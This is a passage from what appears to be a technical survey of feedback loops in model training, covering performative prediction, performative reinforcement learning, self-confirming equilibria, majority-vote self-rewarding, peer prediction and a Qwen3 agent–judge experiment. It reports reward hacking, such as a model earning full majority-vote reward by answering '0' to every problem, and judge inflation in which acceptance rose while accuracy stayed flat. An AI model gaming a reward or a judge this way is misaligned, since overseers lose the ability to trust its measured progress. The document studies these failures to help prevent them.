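Here $\theta^*$ is the optimal parameter. If $\mu_0$ is 4 and the other constants stay the same, $c$ is 4.5. The penalty moves the fixed point from 8 to the optimal value of 0.8, and the risk falls from 40.5 to 8.1. With $\mu_0 = 1$, as in the example above, the formula gives $c = -3$. A negative weight of that size makes the retraining objective concave, so it has no minimum. A penalty that pulls the parameter towards zero can move it from 8 to 0.8, but not from 2 to −0.4, which is on the other side of zero. Their theorem needs a further condition to exclude such cases.

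Even where the remedy works, Kabra and Patel acknowledge that developers can't apply it without good estimates of all four constants, which together describe how the data respond to the model. They suggest that developers could estimate one of them from the variance of the data. Similarly, Miller and colleagues' approach first estimates how the data respond to different models, then minimises the performative risk that the estimate implies. A developer who knows how the data respond can search for the optimum directly, but plain retraining doesn't collect this information.

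Regularisation can also remove the effect of sampling noise, which keeps the model moving around the stable point for ever if each round uses the same finite number of samples. In a one-dimensional mean shift with 100 samples per round, $\mu = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance from the stable point levels off at about 0.12. Kabra and Patel remove this noise with a growing penalty for moving away from the previous model. The penalty vanishes when the model stops moving, so it doesn't change where the loop settles.

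### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends these ideas from predictions to actions. In its framework, the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy would earn more. It is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in its own environment as any other policy would earn in its own.

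Even a problem with one state and two actions shows that the definitions differ. A policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The reward is $0.5 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $0.5 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. If the agent always chooses $b$, both actions have a reward of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to change. That policy is stable, with an average reward of 0.5 per step. If the agent chooses $a$ a quarter of the time and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the reward is 0.45 for $a$ and 0.55 for $b$, and the average rises to 0.525 because the occasional use of $a$ raises the reward for $b$. Retraining moves the agent away from this better policy, because $b$ has the higher reward at every step in the environment the policy produces.

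Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy if the developer adds a large enough penalty on concentrating on particular states and actions. The required penalty can be extreme. With one state, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 90 per cent of the one before), a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and no effect on transitions, its weight must exceed 2,400. At that weight, the penalty would be 60,000 higher for always choosing the same action than for choosing both equally often, while the total reward is at most 10 if each step pays between 0 and 1. The guarantee would then apply to a policy that barely responds to reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their simulated grid world, retraining converged with a weight of 1 when the other agents responded smoothly. They also show that the shortfall from the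 optimum goes to zero as the environment's sensitivity does, if the developer chooses a suitable weight.

More recent algorithms search for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. Their algorithm evaluates pairs of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and uses the difference in their results to estimate which policy changes would improve performance. The estimate includes the environment's response to those changes, which retraining leaves out.

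Such a search could still stop at a local optimum. Chen and Huang rule this out when a bonus for random behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response and the rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. Their optimum is therefore for the reward plus the bonus. In an agent–judge loop, developers would also have to refit the judge on a slightly altered agent's answers for each evaluation, which would take a lot of computation for large models.

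Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removes the sensitivity assumption by letting the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. He distinguishes two forms of stability, both based on how much an alternative policy would gain in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability weights the gain in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state, and global stability weights it by how often the alternative would.

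Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, even one that changes abruptly with the policy, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Global stability has no such general guarantee. In one of his examples, a chain of states leads either to a permanent reward or to none, and a mixture can be exactly locally stable even though every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed amount. An algorithm that converges under almost no assumptions may therefore miss large improvements in states that the agent rarely enters. Even global stability is weaker than optimality, because Mandal's test evaluates an alternative policy only in the existing environments, not in the one that policy would create.

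### The judge as the predictive model

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply performative prediction to iterated RLHF. The predictive model is the judge, with parameters $\theta$, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of prompts and answers produced by training an agent against that judge. The loss measures how badly the judge predicts which answers the labellers prefer. After developers train an agent against the judge, they collect labels on the agent's answers and refit the judge. The judge is performatively stable if refitting leaves it unchanged.

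Wolf and colleagues infer that the agent has not over-optimised a stable judge, since the judge still performs optimally on the answers it leads the agent to give. But "optimally" here means as well as any judge of the same type could. If the judge is too small to recognise a subtle error, or if the labellers miss it, refitting returns the same flawed judge.

They also explain why the convergence theorem doesn't apply to such loops in general. A small change in the judge can change the agent a lot, so no modest $\varepsilon$ describes the response. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and the judge scores one of them 0.01 higher. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by $e$ raised to the power of the score difference divided by the penalty's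 weight. With Wolf and colleagues' default weight of 0.0001, the odds become $e^{100}$ to 1, and the agent would give that answer essentially every time. If refitting the judge reversed the score difference, the agent would switch completely to the other answer.

With a weight of 1, the same reversal would change the first answer's probability only from 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. A strong penalty thus makes convergence easier to prove by making the agent less responsive to the judge, much as in Mandal and colleagues' theorem. In practice, training stops short of the exact optimum, so real agents change less abruptly than the calculation suggests.

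Two other assumptions are doubtful. The first is that the loss is strongly convex. Adding a constant to all the judge's scores for a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss is not strongly convex in those scores, and a neural network's loss is generally not even convex in its parameters. The second is that $D(\theta)$ depends only on the current judge. This is reasonable if developers restart the agent from the same checkpoint in every round, as Bai, Jones and colleagues did. If they continue from the previous agent, the agent's answers also depend on earlier judges.

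This doesn't mean the loop will diverge. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, and Wolf and colleagues' judges improved for about three rounds without meeting them. The distinction between stability and optimality holds however the loop reached its fixed point, because it follows from the definitions.

### From the loop's optimum to human value

If developers could find the performative optimum, they would close what can be called the optimality gap, the difference in the loop's own measure between the point where it settles and the best point. That would still leave the value gap, which is the difference in human value between the loop's optimum and the best that people could have had. Miller and colleagues describe performative risk as the loss that the decision maker experiences on deploying a model, and the definition doesn't require this loss to include everything that matters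 to other people.

We can apply the coin example to the bank by letting heads mean default and $x = +1$ mark applicants the bank considers risky. If the model gave everyone a 0.5 probability of default, 70 per cent of the risky group would default. This rises to 75 per cent at the stable point and about 77 per cent at the performative optimum. The optimum reduces the squared error of the bank's predictions by making risky applicants more likely to default, which many people would not consider an improvement.

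A judge can have the same problem. Suppose one judge leads to an agent that writes pairs of answers, one sound and one broken, and labellers choose the sound one 90 per cent of the time. Another judge leads to an agent that writes pairs of excellent answers, and labellers split 60 to 40 between them. Even if both judges predict these percentages perfectly, the average loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.67 for the second. The first judge has the lower performative risk because its agent's answers are easier to tell apart, although people would much rather have the second agent.

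Closing the optimality gap can therefore make matters worse. Write $h_{\text{best}}$ for the highest human value available, $h_{\text{opt}}$ for the human value at the loop's optimum, and $h_{\text{settled}}$ for the human value where the loop settles. Then

$$h_{\text{best}} - h_{\text{settled}} = (h_{\text{best}} - h_{\text{opt}}) + (h_{\text{opt}} - h_{\text{settled}}).$$

The first bracket is the value gap, and the second is the change in human value from moving the loop to its own optimum, which can be negative. For the toy loop that settled on short answers, the equation is $0 = 5 - 5$, because short answers already had the highest human value available. An algorithm that reliably found the loop's optimum would have moved the agent to long answers, raising its score from 6 to 9 but lowering its value to people from 8 to 3.

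## Self-confirming limits: errors the loop never tests

A judge can stay badly wrong about an answer forever if the agent never gives that answer. People can correctly label everything the agent writes and still not find the mistake. Game theorists have described the same situation for players who learn about one another only from the moves they see.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies, including what they would do in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) relaxes this requirement. Each player still chooses a best reply to their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to be correct about the moves that occur in equilibrium. Players who repeat such an equilibrium never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, however wrong they are about the rest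 of the game.

Suppose a baker is deciding whether to open a shop in a town that already has a bakery. She would lose 1 in a price war and gain 2 without one. She expects a price war, so she stays away and earns 0. But the other baker would have left his prices alone. Staying away is her best choice given her belief, and she could discover that the belief is wrong only by opening the shop.

People can easily misjudge when untested beliefs are harmless. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to Fudenberg and Levine's claim that, under a requirement they called consistency and some further conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium.

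In a training loop, the agent's policy corresponds to the strategy and the judge's scores to the beliefs. A self-confirming limit is a fixed point at which the agent gives the answers that score highest and the judge's scores for those answers are correct. The scores for other answers need not be correct.

### Perfect labels and a missed answer

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. The agent always gives the one with the highest judge score, people label that answer with its exact human value, and developers set the judge's score for it to that label.

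| Answer | Human value | Judge's score at the start | After a label on A | After a label on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent first gives A, and the label lowers A's score to 0.5. B now has the highest score, so the agent gives B. B's label matches its score, so nothing changes from then on. An audit of the agent's current answers would find no error in the judge, yet people get 0.6 when they could have had 0.9.

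The judge initially overrated A and underrated C. The agent gave A because of its high score, and the resulting label corrected that score. The agent avoided C, so C was never labeled and its score was never corrected. Since overrated answers get tried and corrected, developers could start every score at 1. The agent would then try all three answers, the labels would bring the scores down to their true values, and the agent would settle on C. This is practical with three answers, but an essay has far more possible versions than people could label, and most of them are nonsense.

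Real judges also generalise, so a label on one answer changes the scores of similar answers. This can expose a hidden error or make it worse. If A and C are both long, correcting A's score may lower the judge's scores for long answers in general, pushing C's score even lower.

### Exploration and coverage

If the agent instead chooses uniformly at random 5 per cent of the time, it picks C with probability 0.05/3, or about once in 60 draws, and has a 95 per cent chance of picking it within 180 draws. One label then raises C's score to 0.9, and the agent switches to it. Continued exploration lowers the average value only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.888.

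Exploration improves coverage, which is how fully the labelled data include the responses that the agent gives or could give. One measure of coverage for a given policy is the largest ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and that answer's share of the labelled data. For the policy that always gives C, this coverage factor is 60 with exploration, but infinite once the loop has settled on B without exploration.

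The judge's average squared error on a policy's answers is at most the coverage factor times its average squared error on the labelled data. Before the label on C arrives, the judge's score for C is off by 0.7, a squared error of 0.49. An audit that drew answers in the same proportions as the exploring agent would include C only once in 60 draws, so the average squared error would be about 0.008. The judge would look excellent, but its squared error on C, the best answer, would be 60 times that average.

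Uniform exploration doesn't scale to ordinary text. With 10,000 possible answers, exploration would produce any particular one about once in 200,000 draws. A text with two reasonable choices at each of 100 points has about $10^{30}$ versions. Developers can instead draw more varied samples from the agent's own distribution, but this mostly produces answers the agent was already fairly likely to give.

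### When the judge cannot represent the truth

Better coverage corrects the score for C because the judge is able to give C the right score, but some judges aren't. Berk–Nash equilibrium, which the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, covers players whose candidate models of the world may all be wrong. Each player acts optimally according to a model that best fits the resulting data. A best-fitting model minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outcomes and the model's predictions, weighted by how often the player's own actions lead to each situation.

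For a judge, suppose that it can only detect whether an answer is short or long. Short answers have a human value of 0.5. Long answers are worth 0.9 if the agent wrote them carefully and 0.3 if it padded them, and nine in ten of this agent's long answers are padded. The best single score for long answers is their average:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36.$$

This is below 0.5, so the agent settles on short answers. If it explores by writing more of its usual long answers, the average stays at 0.36 however many labels people provide. People give a careful long answer 0.9, which is higher than the judge's score, but refitting can't correct the error because a higher score for all long answers would fit the padded ones worse.

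The best fit also depends on how the agent already behaves. If nine in ten of its long answers had been careful, the judge would have scored long answers at 0.84, and the agent would have settled on them. The same type of judge and the same labellers can therefore support two equilibria, worth 0.5 and 0.84 to people. More labels of the same kind don't move an agent out of the worse equilibrium. Developers need a judge that can distinguish careful answers from padded ones, or a way to change the mix of long answers it is given. Wolf and colleagues' stable judges can have the same defect.

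### Loops that vote on their own answers

Some loops generate their own labels instead of using human ones. In majority voting, the agent answers a question several times and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one, and 0 for the others. Developers use this method mainly in mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Let $p$ be that probability, $q_j$ the probabilities of the other answers, and $s$ the size of a training step ($\eta$ in the paper). If only the most likely answer earns a reward, one step raises $\log p$ by approximately

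$$s\,p\left[(1-p)^2 + \sum_j q_j^2\right].$$

This is always positive, so $p$ rises at every step. The published proof concludes that $\log p$ must converge to its upper bound of 0. This doesn't follow from the rise alone, because a rising sequence can level off below its upper bound. But the formula rules that out. If $p$ levelled off below 1, each step would still raise $\log p$ by at least some fixed amount, and enough steps would push it above 0, which is impossible.

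The loop provably converges, and it provably converges to a wrong answer when the starting model's most likely answer is wrong. Fu and colleagues' log-probability reward has the same effect.

The proof assumes that each answer has its own adjustable parameter, that the penalty for leaving the starting model is negligible, and that the sampled majority is always the model's most likely answer. The last assumption often fails when few answers are sampled. If the wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the right answer wins a majority vote of five samples 32 per cent of the time. When the probabilities are close, a few lucky votes early in training could make the right answer the more likely one, although the wrong answer has the advantage on average.

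Under majority voting, a model can also earn full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out, because its answers always match. They propose rewarding answers that the model's intermediate reasoning steps already favour. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 68.2 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 67.8 with majority voting and 67.4 with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using true answers as the reward. The differences are small, and a model that reasons steadily towards a wrong answer would still earn a high reward.

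### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure what goes wrong in such loops. For each sampled answer, let $r$ be the reward it receives, $r^*$ the reward it deserves (1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong), and $\tilde r$ the reward that the policy's own votes alone would give it. They define three measures:

- Noise is the average of $|r - r^*|$.
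- Coupling is 1 minus the average of $|r - \tilde r|$. It equals 1 if the reward comes entirely from the policy's own votes.
- Skew starts from the ratio of average under-reward to average over-reward. It subtracts the ratio that would result if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers, which is the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Negative values indicate a tilt towards over-reward.

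Suppose that half of the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, 30 per cent are right, and 20 per cent agree on another wrong result. A hard vote gives 1 to the majority answers and 0 to the rest, while a soft vote rewards each answer with the share of the sample that agrees with it.

| Answer | Share | Deserved reward | Hard vote | Noise from hard vote | Soft vote | Noise from soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
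| Wrong majority | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Other wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.80 | | 0.50 |

Tossing a coin to decide each reward would give a noise of 0.5, so the hard vote is much worse than chance on this question. The soft vote has less noise, but the wrong majority answer still gets the highest reward, so training moves in the wrong direction. Coupling is 1 for both votes.

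Skew is harder to interpret. On this question, the hard vote's skew is $0.3/0.5 - 0.3/0.7 = +0.17$, even though over-reward exceeds under-reward. Neither kind of vote can produce a negative skew on a single question. Adding a second question that the model always answers correctly introduces no errors but raises the share of right answers to 65 per cent, so the skew for the two questions together falls to $0.6 - 0.65/0.35 = -1.26$. It falls because evenly spread errors would have denied many right answers their reward, while the vote makes errors only where the majority is wrong.

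Tan and colleagues separated the effects of the three measures by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupting the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At equal noise, errors that depended on the policy did much more damage than errors that didn't, and over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Strong coupling amplified good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong.

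They also ran ordinary majority voting and used the true answers to correct some of its errors. With no corrections, the final accuracy was 57.6 per cent. Correcting a random tenth of the over-rewards raised it to 66.6, correcting half raised it to 83.1, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0. Correcting every under-reward raised it only to 74.8.

In the example above, if developers correct only the over-rewards, all the answers get 0. The training algorithm compares each answer with the group's average, so it learns nothing from this question. If they correct only the under-rewards, the right answer and the wrong majority both get 1, and training still reinforces the mistake. Over-rewards are also more common, affecting 50 per cent of the answers, while under-rewards affect 30 per cent. In the loop with perfect human labels, overrating an answer was the harmless error because it led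 to a correction, but a loop that relies on a vote among its own answers has no source for that correction.

The same arithmetic tests show how much variety voting removes. Before training, the model's average accuracy was 41.5 per cent, but it solved 89.2 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training with majority voting raised average accuracy to 57.4 per cent but cut the share of problems solved at least once to 60.2 per cent. Extra attempts then hardly helped, because the model had settled on one answer to most problems.

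### Slow teachers and ensembles

Developers can weaken the coupling by taking votes from a different model. In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a slowly changing teacher answers each question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the agent. The teacher's weights are a running average of the agent's:

$$\text{teacher}_{t+1} = \alpha\,\text{teacher}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{agent}_t.$$

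If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the teacher takes about 69 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the agent. A brief change in the agent therefore has little effect on its own labels. But the delay doesn't remove the loop's wrong fixed points. If the agent and the teacher both always give the same wrong answer, averaging doesn't change the teacher, and the teacher's votes don't change the agent.

A second version rewords each question and uses the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. This can expose mistakes that depend on the phrasing, but not a misconception that appears in both wordings. A model that answered "0" to everything would still match its own labels.

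Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.31 per cent over other self-rewarding methods, but the gains vary by test. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on a set of competition problems called AMC was 53.5 per cent with the slow teacher and 49.1 with majority voting. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy was 15.8 per cent with majority voting, 14.5 with the slow teacher, and 13.3 with the slow teacher and rewording combined.

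Tan and colleagues use an ensemble, by default two copies of the starting model that train on different questions. The copies pool their votes, and the reward blends a hard vote with a soft one, leaning towards the hard vote when the ensemble is confident. The algorithm also trains on fewer copies of the leading answer when the ensemble disagrees. At the end, the developers merge the copies into one model. The following results are averages over six sets of mathematics problems, for a 7-billion-parameter model:

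| Source of reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's grading of its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| *Co-rewarding* | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The ensemble closes most of the gap between self-rewarding training and training on true answers here, although it still solves fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model. It falls much further behind on the synthetic arithmetic problems, where an ensemble of four reached 71.5 per cent and training on true answers reached 93.2. Self-grading, the method closest to an agent–judge loop, almost halved accuracy on the mathematics problems, but with another model it raised accuracy on general academic subjects from 48.7 to 52.8 per cent.

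An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. Both copies start from the same model, and their joint vote beat the average member by 4.9 percentage points at its peak and 2.1 by the end of training. When the joint majority was wrong, selecting which answers to train on reduced the noise from 65.5 to 50.5 per cent, so the reward was still wrong about half the time.

### Exploration without labels

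Developers can also reward variety directly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong such a reward must be. In its simplest model, a question has $n$ possible answers, and each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. A second term, with weight $c$, pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often.

Suppose one answer has probability $m$ ($M$ in the paper) and the others share the rest equally. Agreement pushes the leading answer up at a rate of $m(m - S)$, where $S$ is the probability that two samples agree. Exploration pushes it down at a rate of $c(m - 1/n)$. The two balance when

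$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,m(1-m).$$

The lower threshold is $c = 1/n$, which this formula gives at $m = 1/n$, where all answers are equally likely. Below this weight, exploration is too weak, and the policy almost always commits to whichever answer was most likely at the start. The upper threshold is $c = n/(4(n-1))$, the largest value of the right-hand side, reached at $m = 1/2$. Above this weight, every policy spreads out evenly. For ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28.

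Between them, the result depends on the starting policy. With ten answers and $c = 0.25$, a policy whose leading answer has probability 0.3 spreads out until every answer has probability 0.1. If the leading answer starts at 0.6, the policy stays committed to it, and its probability settles at 0.66. Preventing a collapse therefore takes less exploration than undoing one, although the policy that spreads out ends up guessing at random.

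A bonus for rare answers can preserve variety without making the policy uniform. Hwang and Hwang add a weight $b$ ($c_b$ in the paper) times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of its group. In a nearly collapsed group of $G$ samples, $G-1$ give the leading answer and one gives something else. The majority reward favours the leading answer by 1, and the bonus favours the other by $b\log(G-1)$, so the bonus wins if

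$$b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}.$$

For groups of eight, this threshold is 0.51. It changes if developers add the bonus after GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In a nearly collapsed group of eight, the standard deviation is small, so the division roughly triples the majority answer's lead. The division also scales up a bonus added beforehand, but not one added afterwards, which therefore needs a weight of about 1.55 to undo a collapse. Preventing a collapse from a varied start takes about 1.38. With groups of 64, undoing a collapse takes 1.95 and preventing one takes 0.57, so a bonus with a weight of 1 would keep a varied policy from collapsing but would not rescue a collapsed one. Tests with multiple-choice questions showed this difference between varied and collapsed starts.

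Hwang and Hwang also tested the bonus on 128 MATH-500 problems with free-form answers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They chose problems so that the model's initial top answer was wrong on half of them, and started every run from a varied policy. Without a bonus, the model collapsed onto a single answer on 66 to 79 per cent of the problems they tracked. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2 per cent. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, and the model still collapsed on 62 to 77 per cent.

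With the successful bonus, the model solved 71.0 per cent of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.1 per cent without it. But the bonus reduced accuracy on a single attempt to 36.5 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent without it. Before training, single-attempt accuracy was 35.4 per cent.

Exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. In the mathematical model, it preserves the order of the answers' probabilities, so the right answer may keep some probability but doesn't become more likely than the wrong one. In a real network, parameters shared across questions can change the order, but not specifically in favour of right answers. Exploration worked in the three-answer example because a person labelled C as soon as it appeared. A voting loop can give rare answers a bonus, but the bonus is the same whether they are right or wrong.

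If a model's samples still include the right answer, some other way of selecting it is needed. Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model to select one of 32 new answers to each problem. The selected answer was right 56.9 per cent of the time after training with the bonus, 52.6 per cent after training without it, and 60.3 per cent when the answers came from the untrained model.

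## Shared error: when agent and judge agree and are both wrong

A voting loop rewards an answer for matching other answers, and an agent–judge loop rewards it for matching the judge's opinion of what is right. Neither reward depends on the truth, so an agent and a judge that share a misconception can both do well. Economists encountered this problem before language models existed, in work on peer prediction, the design of payments for people whose reports nobody can check.

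### Paying people to agree

The simplest scheme is output agreement. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes it as paying each person whose report matches another person's report on the same task. Suppose two graders read the same essays. Each grader finds half of them good, and their impressions match 70 per cent of the time. If the other grader is honest, an honest report earns 0.7 on average and a false one earns 0.3, the same odds that *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) uses in its example. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But a grader can also say "good" every time without reading anything:

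| Average payment to each grader | Second grader is honest | Second grader always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| First grader is honest | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| First grader always says "good" | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If both graders always say "good", neither gains by becoming honest, so this is also an equilibrium, and it has a higher payoff than honesty. The same is true if both always say "bad". Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the honest equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest payoff in the original peer-prediction scheme either, but they modify the scheme so that it does when there are only two possible signals.

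The graders could also read carefully and then swap the labels, saying "bad" for every good essay and "good" for every bad one. They would agree with each other as often as honest graders do and earn the same 0.7. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of payment schemes, honesty can't always pay strictly more than such relabelling. This is the two-worlds argument applied to payments instead of a training loop.

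Honesty may not be an equilibrium. Output agreement, which pays graders when their reports match, rewards honesty only if a grader who sees something thinks others most likely saw it too. Suppose a match pays 1 and four in five graders miss a subtle error. If the others report honestly, a grader who notices the error earns 0.2 on average by reporting it and 0.8 by approving the essay. *Peer Truth Serum* proves that no payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every belief people might hold about one another.

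### Cheap signals

One repair is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, which the scheme estimates from how often the two graders use each label on separate sets of essays. Honest graders match 70 per cent of the time and would match 50 per cent by chance, so they earn 0.2. Graders who always say "good" match every time, but would also match every time by chance, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) generalises the idea to more than two labels and proves that no equilibrium then gives graders a higher reward than honesty, and that graders who report without looking at the essays earn strictly less.

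That proof assumes each grader has only one piece of information about each essay. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) drops the assumption. Every student can see an essay's length at a glance. If half the essays are long and both graders call those, and only those, "good", they always agree. Chance agreement is still 50 per cent, so each earns 0.5, more than the 0.2 for careful reading.

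Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee that careful honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if it works from the reports alone and has no prior knowledge of how the signals behave. Such a scheme can't distinguish the intended signal from another that people share. They propose comparing some reports with a trusted evaluator's, and find that this takes fewer trusted evaluations when the other reports earn a flat payment than when peer prediction determines their payment.

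In an agent–judge loop, plausibility, like length, can lead the agent and judge to agree on a wrong answer. A confident answer with tidy working is easier to recognise than a correct one, and models that learned from similar text recognise it in similar ways. Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural among people because it takes extreme coordination. In a training loop, the algorithm provides that coordination by moving the agent towards whatever the judge accepts.

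### Agreement games between language models

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agreement game between two ways of querying one language model. A generator receives a secret instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer. A discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received, and both score 1 if the guess is right. For the question of where Barack Obama was born, the generator can answer "Honolulu" when told to be correct and "Nairobi" when told to be incorrect. If the generator swaps these answers and the discriminator also reverses its guesses, both still score 1.

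To avoid this false convention, Jacob and colleagues penalise both players for moving away from their initial policies, which come from the pretrained model. Play then provably approaches a set of equilibria. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 65-billion-parameter version on several benchmarks. But the convergence proof doesn't require the initial policies to favour the correct answer, Honolulu, so any truth in the result comes from pretraining.

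*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that honest and informative answers are better predictors of other models' answers. This should work well when models make different mistakes. But a misconception that most of the models share also helps predict their answers, so the method should work less well the more their errors overlap.

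### An experiment with a hidden check

In a 2026 preprint, a single researcher tested whether an actual training loop drifts towards shared error by training Alibaba's Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3 served as both agent and judge. In each of two rounds, the agent answered 128 questions four times each. The judge saw the question, the answer and the working, but no reference answer, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Direct preference optimisation then trained the agent to favour answers scoring at least 0.5 over those scoring less.

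The researcher measured accuracy on 1,319 separate questions by comparing each final answer with the correct number. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access to this check. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

In a control run, the researcher kept the same training algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the known answers. The result points to the judge's reward, not the algorithm, as the source of the inflation. Accuracy didn't improve in the control run either, so the judge's reward can't fully explain the flat accuracy, but it did make the agent appear to improve.

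### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. In this experiment, it grew from 0.52 to 0.74. Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, $g$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge accepts $ag + (1-a)f$ of all answers, so

$$\text{gap} = ag + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - a(1-g).$$

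The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at $1 - a$, when the judge accepts everything ($f = g = 1$). At an accuracy of 0.20 this maximum is 0.80, and the loop reached more than nine-tenths of it. The judge must have accepted at least $(0.94 - 0.20)/0.80$, or about 93 per cent, of the wrong answers, and more if it rejected any right ones.

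The gap can be zero even when the judge is inaccurate, because the wrong answers it accepts can offset the right answers it rejects. If half the answers are right and the judge misjudges a fifth of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, the gap is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$.

The ceiling falls as the agent improves. The researcher repeated the experiment with four sizes of model, checking each on 128 test questions that were slightly easier than the full set:

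| Parameters | Accuracy after training | Judge's acceptance | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8 billion | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 14 billion | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A larger model didn't reduce the gap much below its ceiling, although that model was also the judge. The loop is most exposed to shared error on tasks the agent usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks where developers most want a judge.

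These accuracies are very low for grade-school mathematics because, in the main setting, the researcher turned off the models' thinking mode and asked for a short structured answer. With reasoning on, the gap was only about 0.09. The headline result therefore shows what can happen when an agent works beyond its ability, and developers shouldn't expect a gap of 0.74 on problems their agent can already solve.

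The inflation also doesn't always occur. When Google's Gemma 3 12B was both agent and judge, acceptance rose from 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 in all five.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

Adding judges from other model families did not eliminate shared error. The researcher showed the Qwen agent's answers to a Llama and a Gemma judge as well, and accepted an answer only if all three judges did. This panel accepted 55 per cent of wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65 per cent over three runs.

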